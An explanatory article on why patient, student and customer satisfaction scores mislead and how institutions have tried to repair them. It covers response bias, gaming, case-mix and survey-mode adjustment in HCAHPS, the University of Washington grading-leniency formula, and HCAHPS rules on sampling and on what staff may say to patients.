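# How institutions repaired misleading satisfaction scores, and how well the repairs worked

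## Why approval scores mislead and what a remedy can change

A satisfaction score, also called an approval score, summarizes what patients, students or customers say they thought of a service. Hospitals, universities and companies collect these scores partly because questionnaires are cheap and partly because people who use a service notice things an inspector would miss. Managers and governments then began using the scores to set pay, decide promotions and compare hospitals on public websites. Many of the scores were already unreliable, and attaching rewards to them made some worse.

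### Three kinds of score, and what depends on them

The standard American hospital survey is HCAHPS, the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, has published hospitals' results since 2008. According to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), each hospital, or a survey firm working for it, contacts a random sample of adult patients between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge, by mail, telephone, web or a combination, and asks them 32 questions. Most are experience reports, which ask whether or how often something specific happened. Two are global ratings, which ask for an overall judgement. Patients score the hospital from 0 to 10 and say whether they would recommend it. The headline figure is the "top-box" score, which CMS's *Summary Analyses* defines as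 the share of patients who chose the most favourable answer, such as "Always" or a 9 or 10.

HCAHPS scores affect how much hospitals are paid. In fiscal year 2027, CMS withholds 2% of base payments from about 3,000 hospitals and redistributes the money by performance, according to its *FY 2027 Baseline Measures Report Overview* (2025). A hospital that earns back 3%, for example, gains 1% on every claim. In a typical year, about half of hospitals gain and half lose. HCAHPS supplies a quarter of the points, so it determines roughly half a percent of those payments. Some health systems also break up the hospital's score to compare and reward individual doctors and nurses, a use for which the survey is unsuitable, according to *(Dis)Incentivizing Patient Satisfaction Metrics*.

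Student ratings are end-of-course questionnaires in which students judge a course or its teacher. Universities use them when deciding on merit raises and promotions, often without other evidence about teaching. University of California policy requires more than one kind of evidence about teaching in every review file, but numerical ratings are frequently the only kind included, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Academic Council Teaching Evaluation Task Force* (2020).

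Many companies measure customer satisfaction with the Net Promoter Score, which the consultant Fred Reichheld introduced in 2003. Customers rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the company to a friend. Those who answer 9 or 10 are "promoters", 7 or 8 "passives", and 0 to 6 "detractors". The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. Two-thirds of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, used the system by 2021, according to Harvard Business Review's *Net Promoter 3.0* (2021). Some companies report the score to investors, and some have based bonuses on it.

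### Four sources of distortion

Each of these numbers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters, such as good care, learning, or customers who return because the firm treated them well. Four things make the proxy diverge from what it stands for.

Approval scores can mislead because they depend on who answers and under what conditions. Students who fill in the questionnaire at the end of the week often give higher marks, according to *Student evaluations of teaching and the development of a comprehensive measure*. Black, Hispanic and younger adults answer surveys less often than others, according to *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients*. CMS's *Summary of HCAHPS Survey Results* (2026) puts the response rate at 23% for patients discharged between October 2024 and September 2025. Universities made their own response problem worse by moving from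 paper forms in class to web forms. A comparison by Dommeyer and colleagues, cited by the University of California Academic Senate, found response rates of 70% on paper and 29% online.

Low response rates distort comparisons between hospitals mainly when the hospitals lose different sorts of patients, which often happens. In an English survey of cancer patients, hospital response rates ran from 38.9% to 77.4%. *Do Differential Response Rates to Patient Surveys Between Organizations Lead to Unfair* reports that hospitals with higher rates tended to score better on every question, and that patients at low-response hospitals were younger and came from poorer areas. Differences in the mix of patients explained 58% of the variation in response rates and chance explained another 32%, so only about a tenth could be due to anything the hospitals did.

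The question also makes some answers easier to give than others. Patients who tick "good" often have complaints. Burt, Newbould and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the meaning of ‘good’ or ‘very good’ patient evaluations of care*, filmed 50 patients seeing 32 family doctors in England and gave the patients a questionnaire straight afterwards. They later interviewed each patient while playing back the film. Two doctors who had not seen the questionnaires then sorted the interview statements into positive, neutral and negative. Where a patient had ticked "very good", 84.6% of the statements were positive. Where a patient had ticked "good", only 41.9% were positive and 18.9% were negative. One patient who had given a favourable rating told the interviewer that the doctor "wasn't very caring". Nobody ticked "poor" for anything, even though the researchers had recruited practices from the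 bottom quarter of the national survey. The study is small, and the true share of negative statements behind a "good" could be anywhere from about 7% to 43%, but the difference between the two ratings is too large to put down to chance.

Vague questions also leave room for prejudice. The University of California Academic Senate describes an experiment by MacNell and colleagues in which two instructors in an online course each taught under a male and a female identity. Students gave higher ratings to the instructor they thought was male, whoever was teaching. The university's teaching centres therefore advise against questions about "warmth" and "helpfulness".

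Approval scores are also limited by what respondents know when they answer, which better wording cannot change. A student in the last week of term can tell whether the lectures were clear, but not whether the course prepared them well for the next one. Researchers disagree about how much student ratings measure. Even those who defend the ratings accept that students cannot judge a teacher's command of the subject or how well a course fits the curriculum, according to the University of California Academic Senate. Similarly, a patient two weeks out of hospital knows whether a nurse explained the new tablets, but not whether the new hip will still work in a year.

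The last source is how the people being scored respond to pressure. Pressure means how much depends on the score for them, such as pay, promotion or publicity, and so how hard they work to raise it. Some of that work improves service. The rest is gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Reichheld's own examples, in Harvard Business Review, include employees who plead "I'll lose my job if you don't rate me a 10", firms that offer free oil changes for a 10, and firms that never survey customers whose claims they have denied.

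A company can raise its score without making any customer better off, either by leaving unhappy customers off the mailing list or by pleading for higher ratings. If 100 customers include 50 promoters, 30 passives and 20 detractors, the score is 50 − 20 = 30. Leaving ten of the detractors off the mailing list makes promoters 55.6% of the remaining 90 and detractors 11.1%, which raises the score to 44. Persuading ten of the passives to give a 9 instead of an 8 raises the original score to 40.

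Medicine has subtler versions. Doctors in *Integrating qualitative research methods into care improvement efforts* described patients with uncomplicated sinusitis who expected a prescription, and linked unneeded antibiotics to their own satisfaction ratings. A similar worry about opioids lay behind the removal of pain questions from HCAHPS, and a teacher may buy better ratings through grading leniency, that is, higher grades than the work merits. None of this requires a cynic. Of 107 physicians treating spine pain who answered the survey in *The effect of patient satisfaction scores on physician job satisfaction and burnout*, 23 said the scores affected their pay, 39 said they figured in performance reviews, and 54 felt pressure to emphasise them. (Physicians with a grievance may have been readier to reply, so the survey has the weakness it describes.)

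Widespread gaming produces a Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops being a useful guide once people gain by raising it. The effect is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed the problem in targets for the money supply.

### Error before pressure, and error because of it

Who answers, which answers the question encourages and what respondents can know all distort a satisfaction score, even when nobody has a stake in it. People game the score only when something depends on it. Anyone repairing a score needs to know which kind of error is larger, because the remedies differ. Adjusting statistically for the mix of patients will not stop a manager from leaving angry patients off the survey list. Taking the score out of the pay formula removes the manager's motive, but patients will still tick "good" when they mean something worse.

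The two kinds of error also interact, because gaming mostly exploits existing weaknesses. A firm can drop its unhappy customers because it controls who receives the survey. Pleading for a 10 works because giving one has no downside for the customer. Where lenient grading works, it does so because students can see their grades more easily than their learning. A tighter survey may therefore leave less room for gaming, and a crude one may be good enough when little depends on its scores.

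An error that affects every score equally doesn't change a ranking. If all patients are equally polite, the best hospital still ranks first, which is why Burt and colleagues trust relative scores more than absolute ones. Gaming is unlikely to be so even, since some managers will plead and bribe and others won't. When managers are under pressure to raise their scores, the ranking therefore starts to shift in favour of the least scrupulous.

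### Reading the signs

Someone who inherits a suspect score usually has the data and little else. Some patterns point towards particular distortions:

| Sign in the data | Likely distortion | Remedies to try |
|---|---|---|
| Scores bunched at the top | The question invites polite answers | Experience reports in place of global ratings; new answer scales |
| Units with fewer replies score lower | Different sorts of people are answering | Statistical correction for who is served (case-mix adjustment); one sampling rule for all |
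| Scores that track grades | Grading leniency, or students judging their grade instead of the teaching | Adjustment for grades; classroom observation; measured learning gains |
| A jump when bonuses begin | Gaming | Outside control of the survey; less pressure on the score |
| A gap between approval and outcomes | Respondents cannot yet know the result | Health questionnaires before and after treatment; later surveys; a combined score that includes outcomes |

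Each of these signs can also have an innocent explanation. CMS reports that 72% of patients in the average hospital give a 9 or 10, which may reflect politeness, or may mean that most hospital stays go reasonably well. Good teaching could raise both grades and ratings. A jump in scores after bonuses begin may mean that the bonuses worked as intended, so it helps to check whether the number of surveys sent, the share of customers replying or the number of complaints changed at the same time. If the score jumps while repeat business and complaints stay the same, gaming is the more likely explanation. A gap between approval and outcomes can mean that the outcome measure is poor or that it leaves out something patients value, such as kindness.

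### Three questions for any remedy

A remedy can make the score a better measure, change how the people being scored behave, or improve the outcome the score stands in for, such as health or learning.

A remedy can improve the score or the service without improving both. Small classes tend to give higher student ratings, so if a university corrects its ratings for class size, comparisons between lecturers may become fairer even if no lecturer teaches differently and no student learns more. If a hospital stops paying doctors by satisfaction score, unneeded prescriptions might fall, which would benefit patients even though the score would be as crude as before.

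In *Made to Measure*, Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle (2020) set out a chain of four assumptions about patient surveys, taken from Baldie and colleagues: staff must believe the measure is valid, the feedback must prompt them to try to improve, their efforts must observably change practice, and those changes must improve the experience of later patients. Repairing a survey directly affects the measure's validity, but the later steps depend on people. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies in which staff questioned the data more when the results were critical than when they were flattering.

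Most evaluations test only whether the score became a better measure, largely for practical reasons. A statistician can test a correction on existing survey data. Finding out whether staff act differently requires watching them or going through their records, and finding out whether patients or students end up better off requires outcome data, a comparison group and often years. According to Mitchell and colleagues, many studies of patient surveys record only what doctors and other staff think the impact has been.

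Researchers who went further mostly found little improvement. Mitchell and colleagues describe one programme that gave healthcare providers planning meetings, written guides and help with their data. Half of the providers surveyed carried out an improvement project, and none reported a statistically significant gain. *Six years of measuring patient experiences in Belgium* (Van Wilder, Vanhaecht and colleagues, 2020) followed 44 of the 46 acute hospitals in Flanders from 2014 to 2019. It found limited improvement and no association between patients' reports and the hospitals' improvement strategies, although the study was observational and other changes could have masked an effect. These studies tested measuring and reporting, and their surveys were not necessarily flawed, but a repaired survey also depends on healthcare staff to act on its results.

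Part of the explanation may be that effort goes into collecting feedback rather than acting on it. Sheard, Peacock and colleagues (2018), in *What's the problem with patient experience feedback?*, talked to 50 ward staff and managers at three hospital trusts in the north of England and concluded that collecting feedback had become an industry in itself, which took time and money but rarely led to improvement. The systematic review *Patient feedback to improve quality of patient-centred care in public hospitals* similarly found that collecting and reporting patients' experiences does not improve care unless staff get the chance, and some help, to discuss the results in their own units and act on them.

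## Adjusting scores for who answers and how students are graded

Two hospitals can give equally good care and still get different scores because one treats older patients or surveys by telephone. Case-mix adjustment, which CMS calls patient-mix adjustment, statistically corrects for differences in who is being served. It is a natural first remedy because it needs no new questionnaire and no cooperation from the people being scored. The University of Washington has used the same method to remove the effect of generous grading from student ratings, but researchers dispute that use much more.

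### How the correction works

HCAHPS belongs to a family of American patient surveys called CAHPS, which share a method of adjustment. In *The Rationale for Case-Mix and Mode Adjustments to AHRQ's CAHPS Surveys*, Elliott explains that analysts adjust for characteristics that patients bring with them and that change their answers even when the care is the same, such as age and education. They don't adjust for staffing, although patients report better experiences where there are more staff, because the hospital decides how many people to employ and its score should reflect that decision. Elliott also rules out adjusting for characteristics of the whole hospital, such as its region or whether it runs for profit, because that would assume that hospitals of every kind are equally good.

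The analyst then estimates how much each characteristic changes the answers. The tool is a regression, an equation that predicts each patient's answer from the patient's characteristics and the hospital that treated them:

answer = hospital's own level + b × characteristic + chance

Each hospital has its own level in the equation, so the estimate of b comes only from comparing patients within the same hospital. If patients with degrees give lower marks than patients without them at the same hospital, the hospital's quality shouldn't be the reason. Comparing patients across hospitals would mix the effect of education with the effect of hospital quality, since educated patients may live near better hospitals.

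The last step is to subtract the effect, in proportion to how unusual the hospital's patients are:

adjusted score = raw score − b × (hospital's average − national average)

A hospital with typical patients keeps its raw score. One with many generous markers loses points, and one with many harsh markers gains them.

### The HCAHPS calculation

CMS adjusts each quarter's results separately, first for mode (how the survey reaches the patient) and then for patient mix. Hospitals may choose among six modes: mail, telephone, mail followed by telephone, and three versions that start on the web. The mode correction converts every score to what the hospital could have expected from a mail survey. Hospitals estimating their own results can make the two corrections in either order, according to CMS's *Technical Notes for HCAHPS Star Ratings* (2026).

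The patient-mix correction covers these factors, which CMS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026) lists with their current values:

- education, in six levels
- the patient's own rating of their overall health and, since July 2018, of their mental health
- language spoken at home
- age, in eight bands
- sex combined with type of care (medical, surgical or maternity), plus terms that let the effect of age differ for surgical and maternity patients
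- how quickly the patient replied compared with others from the same hospital
- whether the stay was planned, since January 2025

The list includes speed of reply because people who answer late tend to be less positive. Without this correction, a hospital that persuaded more patients to reply would lose points because it would hear from more late repliers.

The planned-stay factor comes from a new question, "Was this hospital stay planned in advance?", and only "Yes, definitely" counts as planned. *Updated Adjustment of the HCAHPS Survey for New Modes of Survey Administration* (Elliott, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) found that patients with planned stays reported better experiences than otherwise similar patients, and that the other factors did not already account for the difference.

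Suppose a hospital does a lot of scheduled surgery and surveys its patients by telephone, and 80% of their answers on communication with nurses are "Always". Its patients are somewhat better educated and healthier than average, and half had planned stays. Otherwise they match patients nationally. The corrections below are the current ones, and the telephone figure comes from the table CMS has used since January 2025.

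| Step | This hospital | National average | CMS correction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone survey | | | −5.4 | −5.40 |
| Planned stay | 50% | 20.35% | −4.78 × difference in share | −1.42 |
| Education (1 to 6) | 4.273 | 3.773 | +1.63 per level | +0.82 |
| Self-rated health (1 excellent, 5 poor) | 2.659 | 2.959 | +3.42 per level | −1.03 |

The corrections total −7.03 points, so the hospital's 80% becomes 72.97%. For the published figure, CMS averages four quarters, giving more weight to quarters with more eligible patients, and rounds only at the end. CMS prints each effect with its sign already reversed, so the corrections are added. For example, patients answer more positively after planned stays, so the correction for those stays is negative.

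Each of the eleven published measures has its own corrections, and some are much larger than those in the example. For some groups, the correction is far larger for the overall rating than for reports of specific experiences. Patients who speak Spanish at home are 13.3 points more likely than English speakers in the same hospital to give an overall rating of 9 or 10, but only 1.3 points more likely to say that nurses "always" communicated well. Patients aged 18 to 24 are 15.8 points less likely than those over 85 to give a 9 or 10, but only 2.5 points less likely to say that nurses "always" communicated well.

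Most hospitals have an ordinary mix of patients, so the patient-mix correction is usually small. According to Elliott, a few hospitals with very unusual patients typically get large upward corrections, while many others get small downward ones.

### Why telephone surveys score higher

The mode correction needs an experiment, because hospitals choose their own survey mode. If richer hospitals both give better care and prefer the telephone, ordinary survey data would overstate how much the telephone raises scores. CMS's *Mode and Patient-mix Adjustment of the CAHPS® Hospital Survey (HCAHPS)* (2008) describes the randomized trial that CMS ran in 2006 to avoid this problem. The trial included 27,229 discharges from 45 randomly chosen hospitals and split each hospital's patients equally among four modes: mail, telephone, mail with telephone follow-up, and a phone call that passed the patient to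 an automated keypad survey. One organisation did all the surveying, so differences between survey firms could not affect the result.

In *Effects of Survey Mode, Patient Mix, and Nonresponse*, Elliott, Zaslavsky and Goldstein (2009) found that the 7,555 patients who replied gave more positive answers by telephone or keypad than by mail or by mail with telephone follow-up. Some of these effects could move a hospital by more than 30 percentile points in the rankings, enough to lift it from the middle to the top fifth. The effects of survey mode were similar across hospitals and generally larger than the total effect of patient mix. A health system that adjusts for age and illness but lets each hospital choose its survey mode therefore generally leaves the larger error uncorrected.

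Elliott offers two reasons why telephone answers run higher. People give kinder answers to a live interviewer than on paper. They also tend to choose the last option they hear, and HCAHPS interviewers read the scale from "never" to "always". He thinks the order of the options may matter more, partly because reversing the order can reverse the effect.

Mode effects also change over time. CMS's *HCAHPS Survey Mode Adjustment* (2022) lists corrections from trials in 2016 and 2021. For hospitals using mail with telephone follow-up, the correction for staff responsiveness went from −3.4 points to +1.7 when CMS adopted the newer figures for patients discharged from January 2023. That switch alone raised those hospitals' adjusted scores by about five points. Some of the change may reflect how people now answer surveys and some may be chance, but an old correction can itself distort scores.

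Another weakness of the 2021 trial is that its hospitals were mostly large. According to *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients*, 91% had at least 200 beds, compared with 28% of all HCAHPS hospitals. Applying the trial's results to small hospitals therefore relies on the 2006 finding that mode effects barely vary between hospitals.

The 2006 trial also tested whether the scores were distorted because about 70% of eligible patients did not reply. CMS used hospital records to predict who would answer and gave more weight to the kinds of patients who rarely did. The weights added nothing once it had adjusted for patient mix, so it concluded that no further correction was necessary. But the records covered only age, sex, type of care, emergency admission and whether the patient left sick or against medical advice, so the test could not rule out distortion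 from other differences, such as how angry patients were.

### When adjustment excuses poor care

The method assumes that patients in the same hospital get the same care and differ only in how they answer. If their care also differs, the adjustment removes some of that difference from the scores. According to CMS, a patient in poor health is 12.9 points less likely than one in excellent health to say that doctors "always" communicated well, so the adjustment raises the scores of hospitals with sicker patients. Very sick people may judge the same conversation more harshly, but doctors may also explain less to people who are exhausted or confused, and the regression can't separate the two effects.

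The planned-stay factor raises the same difficulty. Patients who arrive as emergencies may be frightened and hard to please, in which case the correction is fair. But they may also wait longer for a bed and see more staff who don't know them, problems a hospital can do something about.

CMS uses one national coefficient for each factor, which limits how much poor care the adjustment can hide. The adjustment offsets only the typical shortfall, so a hospital that neglects its sickest patients more than other hospitals do will still lose points. But it hides any failing that hospitals share. Elliott accepts that hospitals with disadvantaged patients may score lower even after good adjustment, and regards that as a true finding about unequal care. He recommends publishing separate scores for different groups of patients, which would also reveal some of the shared failings, such as bad communication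 reported by people in poor health almost everywhere.

### Five explanations for generous grades and high ratings

Students who expect higher grades give higher ratings. Under Elliott's rule, ratings shouldn't be adjusted for this, because teachers control grades just as hospitals control staffing. Adjusting for grades makes sense only if higher grades raise ratings for reasons unrelated to good teaching, and in 1997 two psychologists at the University of Washington set out to show that they do.

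Greenwald and Gillmore, in *Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings*, used questionnaires from at least 200 courses in each of several terms. The link between expected grades and ratings averaged 0.45 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. They compared five explanations:

1. **Teaching effectiveness.** Good teachers produce more learning, which earns both high grades and high ratings.
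2. **General motivation.** Keen students work harder in all their courses and also appreciate them more.
3. **Course-specific motivation.** Students work harder in, and think better of, the particular courses that interest them.
4. **Attribution.** Students credit high grades to themselves and blame low grades on the teaching.
5. **Leniency.** Students reward a teacher who grades generously and punish one who doesn't.

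Of the five explanations, only attribution and leniency involve grades changing the ratings. To choose among the five, Greenwald and Gillmore looked for four further patterns in the data and found all four.

Among students in the same class with the same teacher, those who expected higher grades gave higher ratings. Ratings were more strongly linked to relative grades, meaning the grade a student expected compared with their usual one, than to the expected grade itself. In one term, about 100 instructors added questions about things that have little to do with teaching. Students who expected better grades gave higher ratings than their classmates even to the instructor's handwriting, the audibility of the instructor's voice and the classroom equipment. Students also reported doing more work in courses with low expected grades, the opposite of what one would expect if high grades came from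 hard work or inspiring teachers.

| Explanation | Link within a class | Stronger for relative grades | Handwriting and equipment | More work where grades are low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching effectiveness | no | no | no | no |
| General motivation | yes | no | no | no |
| Course-specific motivation | yes | yes | no | no |
| Attribution | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| Leniency | yes | yes | yes | yes |

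Greenwald and Gillmore concluded that leniency was the best explanation. They estimated that a teacher who went from grading one standard deviation below the university's average to grading one above it could rise from the 31st percentile of ratings to the 69th.

The case for leniency is weaker than the table suggests, because the table shows only how each explanation does on its own. Good teaching could explain much of the difference between classes while attribution explains the differences among students in the same class. University committees compare teachers, so they need to understand the differences between classes, and only the workload pattern is direct evidence about those.

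### The University of Washington's formula

The university built a correction on this research. Its page on adjusted ratings gives the formula for the question about "the course as a whole", which students rate on a scale whose midpoint for a class is the median:

adjusted median = median − [2.487 + (0.003292 × ER) − (0.143 × LS) + (0.337 × RG) − 3.8829]

ER is the percentage of students taking the course for their major or minor, as an elective or for some other reason of their own, rather than to meet a programme or distribution requirement. LS is the natural logarithm of the class size. RG, the relative grade, is the class's average answer to a question about whether students expect a higher or lower grade than in their other courses, from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). The first four terms in the brackets predict the class's rating from these values, and 3.8829 is the baseline. The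 difference is subtracted from the class's rating if the prediction is above the baseline and added if it is below.

The University of Washington also publishes the corrections as a table, which makes them easy to apply by hand. Compare a large compulsory course with a small elective:

| | Large compulsory course | Small elective |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rating | 3.60 | 4.55 |
| Taking it by choice | 25%: +0.17 | 100%: −0.10 |
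| Class size | 100: +0.19 | 10: −0.14 |
| Relative grade | 3.5: +0.45 | 5.5: −0.23 |
| Total correction | +0.81 | −0.47 |
| Adjusted rating | 4.41 | 4.08 |

The elective was almost a full point ahead before the adjustment and is a third of a point behind after it. (The formula gives +0.79 and −0.46; the table's figures differ because they are rounded.) More than half of the compulsory course's gain comes from the adjustment for its low grades, so a promotion committee's view of these two teachers depends heavily on whether low grades actually lowered the rating.

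Over more than 25,000 classes, the three factors together explained 20% of the variation in ratings (an R² of 0.20), and adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with raw ones. The 0.89 follows from the 0.20, because what a regression leaves unexplained always correlates with the original at the square root of 1 − R², here 0.894. It is therefore not independent evidence that the adjustment is small. Individual courses can move a lot when the correlation is high. When Greenwald and Gillmore adjusted 254 courses for grading and class size, about a tenth moved up or down by more than 30% of the ranking, and courses originally near the middle ended up everywhere from the top to the bottom.

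### Leniency or learning?

Marsh and Roche, who had spent years developing a student questionnaire, thought the correction would penalize good teachers. In *Making Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness Effective* (1997), they put the correlation between a class's average expected grade and its overall ratings at about 0.20, well below the Washington figure, and argued that much of it reflects learning.

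Their best evidence came from courses with many sections, in which different teachers prepare students for the same final exam. A lenient teacher can't raise the marks on a shared exam. Sections that did better on the exam still tended to rate their instructor higher overall, with an average correlation of 0.45 across 41 studies. Since leniency can play little part in that correlation, learning could also explain the smaller one between ratings and grades. Marsh and Roche also found that harder courses got slightly better ratings, and that teachers who described themselves as easy graders got slightly worse ones.

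Marsh and Roche also objected to Greenwald and Gillmore's use of patterns within a class. A teacher's leniency is the same for every student in the room, they argued, so differences among classmates are not evidence about it. Greenwald and Gillmore answered that the theories make different predictions about classmates, so those differences are a fair test. They thought the best evidence would come from changing how generously teachers grade and watching the ratings. Researchers had tried this in the 1970s and 1980s, sometimes by giving students false grades, but Marsh and Roche dismissed those experiments as unethical, unrealistic and weak in their results, and put more trust in the evidence from shared exams.

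Wellesley College, a selective women's college near Boston, later provided a more natural experiment. From autumn 2004 it told teachers that the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, a B+. Science and economics departments already graded below that, so only the high-grading departments, mostly in the humanities and other social sciences, had to lower their grades. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared the two groups before and after the policy began.

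Average grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 of a letter grade relative to the other departments. Ratings of their teachers fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale. The share of students who "strongly recommended" the teacher fell by 5 percentage points from 61%, and the share who did not recommend the teacher rose from about 5% to just over 7%. Almost all Wellesley students fill in the questionnaire because it lets them see their grades sooner, so a change in who replied can't explain the drop.

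This is better evidence than a correlation, since the college imposed the change and teachers had not become worse. But enrolment in the affected courses fell by almost a fifth, so slightly different students may have been giving the ratings, although their entry test scores did not change. Some students may also have been annoyed at the policy rather than at their own grade. The study can't separate leniency from attribution either, but that hardly matters for adjustment, because under both a lower grade lowers a teacher's score for the same teaching. Gorry (2017), in *The impact of grade ceilings on student grades and course evaluations*, also found that course evaluations fell significantly under a stricter ceiling of 2.8.

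The argument that high ratings reflect learning has also weakened somewhat. Stroebe's *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching* cites findings that classes that rate a teacher highly get better grades in that course but worse grades in later ones. This is roughly what we would expect if lenient grading raised ratings, and it is a reason to doubt exams taken at the end of the same course as a measure of learning.

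Lenient grading probably does raise ratings, so universities are right to worry about it, but the Wellesley result doesn't show that the Washington formula subtracts the right amount. The formula's coefficient of 0.337 covers everything that connects grades with ratings, including any effect of students learning more, so teachers whose students do unusually well because of the teaching will lose points unfairly. Washington concedes that its adjusted figures will not be valid for every class. Showing committees both the raw and adjusted ratings would be safer than showing only the adjusted ones, and a large gap between them is a good reason to look at the teaching directly.

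### Biases that no formula can remove

In *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness* (2016), Boring, Ottoboni and Stark argued that universities cannot adjust for gender bias because it depends on too many things, including the subject and the student's gender. A formula with one coefficient for women teachers would overcorrect in some departments and undercorrect in others.

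An even more basic problem is that the method described above can't measure prejudice that a teacher's students share. It compares people who answered differently about the same provider, and a teacher's gender is the same for every student in the class. A regression can show whether male students rate a woman lower than female students do, but not how much both groups mark her down, because that shared penalty looks the same as slightly worse teaching. The experiment by MacNell and colleagues could measure the penalty only because it changed the teacher's apparent gender and kept the teacher the same, which no university can do for its whole staff.

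### Why adjustment does not stop gaming

Adjustment does remove the reward for a few ways of gaming scores. Elliott notes that a hospital that switches its survey from mail to telephone should expect its raw score to rise but its adjusted score to stay the same. Hospitals also have less reason to avoid patients who rate harshly, and if the Washington coefficient is about right, a teacher gains little by raising everyone's grades. In each case, someone has measured the factor people would manipulate and knows its usual effect.

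Most gaming involves things that nobody has measured. Suppose the nurses in one hospital ask every departing patient to answer "Always". The effect of anything a hospital does to all its patients becomes part of the "hospital's own level" in the regression, which is the adjusted score. If this raises their ratings, the increase therefore counts as better nursing.

Leaving dissatisfied patients off the survey list works just as well. As long as they resemble the other patients in age, health, language and the remaining listed factors, the correction does not change.

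An adjustment can even create a new way to manipulate scores. The Washington formula uses the grades that students expect, so a teacher could warn the class to expect poor marks, collect the questionnaires and then grade generously. Lowering the relative grade from 5.5 to 3.5 would add 0.67 to the adjusted rating, minus any drop caused by students resenting the warning. Hospitals have fewer such opportunities, partly because HCAHPS has strict rules about which patients they survey and when.

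## Controlling who is surveyed and how

No formula can correct a satisfaction score if angry patients never received the questionnaire or nurses coached patients before discharge. The remedy is to stop the people being scored from choosing who is surveyed, when, and with what wording. HCAHPS has detailed rules on all three, while the Friends and Family Test, the feedback question that England's National Health Service (NHS) puts to its patients, mostly leaves these choices to the providers being scored.

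### How HCAHPS chooses patients

The current rulebook is version 19 of the HCAHPS guidelines, which applies to patients discharged since January 2025. CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026) breaks the selection of patients into steps:

1. The hospital lists everyone it discharged.
2. The survey firm keeps adults who stayed at least one night, were alive at discharge and did not have a mainly psychiatric diagnosis.
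3. It removes prisoners, people with a foreign home address, patients discharged to hospices or nursing homes, patients who asked the hospital for "no publicity", and anyone whom state rules protect from such contact.
4. It removes duplicates, such as two patients from one household or one patient with several stays in the month.
5. It draws a random sample from everyone left.

A hospital that wants to survey some wards more heavily than others needs CMS's approval, and the results are then weighted to compensate.

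The sample must be large enough to produce 300 completed surveys over a year, the number CMS considers necessary for a reliable score. Survey firms aim for 335 to be safe. If 17% of discharged patients are ineligible and 26% of the rest reply, then 0.83 × 0.26 = 21.6% of discharges produce a completed survey. The hospital must sample 335 ÷ 0.216, or about 1,551 discharges a year (129 a month). The firm is not allowed to stop when it reaches 300. Otherwise a hospital could stop while its score was high, before it heard from late repliers, who tend to be less positive.

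The guidelines also set the timetable. In a mail survey, the first questionnaire must go out within 42 days of discharge, a second goes out about 21 days later to patients who haven't replied, and the survey closes 49 days after the first mailing. The 32 official questions come first, with fixed wording. A hospital may add up to 12 of its own, but only at the end, where they can't influence the official answers.

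Nearly all hospitals use an outside firm to survey their patients. In the second quarter of 2025, 18 approved firms handled 99.98% of the surveys, and 18 hospitals that ran their own handled the rest. Staff who treat patients are not supposed to find out who replied, so a patient who complains about a nurse has less reason to fear being treated by that nurse again.

### What hospital staff may say

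A hospital that can't choose its respondents can still try to influence them. CMS's *The Use of HCAHPS in Conjunction with Other Hospital Inpatient Surveys* (2009) allows staff to ask patients about their stay as part of caring for them, but advises against anything mainly intended to affect which patients respond or how they answer.

CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024) turned that principle into specific bans. Hospital staff may not wear buttons that read "Always" or "10", tell patients the hospital hopes for a 10, suggest that anyone will benefit from a good rating, show patients the questionnaire in advance, or offer incentives for taking part. They may put up posters encouraging patients to reply. CMS's *HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0 Summary of Changes* (2024) lists no major change to these bans in the final version, and neither does CMS's *Addendum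 to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026), which covers patients discharged since July 2026.

The bans extend to ordinary conversation when it borrows the survey's vocabulary:

| Not allowed | Allowed |
|---|---|
| "Did the nurses always answer your questions?" | "Are the nurses answering your questions?" |
| Asking patients to score their stay from 0 to 10 | "Tell us about your stay." |
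| "Let us know if we are not listening carefully to you." | "Let us know if your room is not comfortable." |

The last pair shows a drawback of the rule. It is useful for a nurse to invite patients to say when they feel ignored, but "listening carefully" is a phrase from the questionnaire. In *Rob Bessler writes…*, a post on a blog for hospital doctors, Bessler compared the practices CMS was trying to stop with the pleas for high scores that customers hear after an oil change. He supported the aim but worried that conscientious hospitals would become afraid of breaking the rule, while others would ignore the bulletin and keep their abnormally high scores.

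### What each rule blocks

| Rule | Gaming it blocks | Gaming it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the full discharge list | Surveying only contented patients | Wrongly recording a patient under a permitted exclusion |
| Counts of excluded patients | Quietly shortening the list | False entries that keep the counts plausible |
| Outside survey firm | Discarding or altering replies | Coaching before the patient goes home |
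| Fixed timetable | Chasing replies only until the score looks good | Choosing a favourable moment within the 42 days |
| Set wording and order | Flattering or leading questions | Teaching patients the survey's vocabulary in advance |
| Ban on soliciting high scores | Buttons, posters, scripts and rewards | A private plea at the bedside |
| Audits | Sloppy or invented data that leave odd patterns | Small, steady manipulation |

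The hospital controls the first step, the discharge list, which is a weak point. CMS encourages hospitals to send the complete list, and a hospital that removes patients itself must give the survey firm its total number of discharges and the number removed under each category. An unusually large category would stand out, but someone would have to check the medical records to find patients who didn't belong in it. The hospital is also the survey firm's client. The firm's incentive to stay honest is that it would lose every hospital it serves if CMS withdrew its approval.

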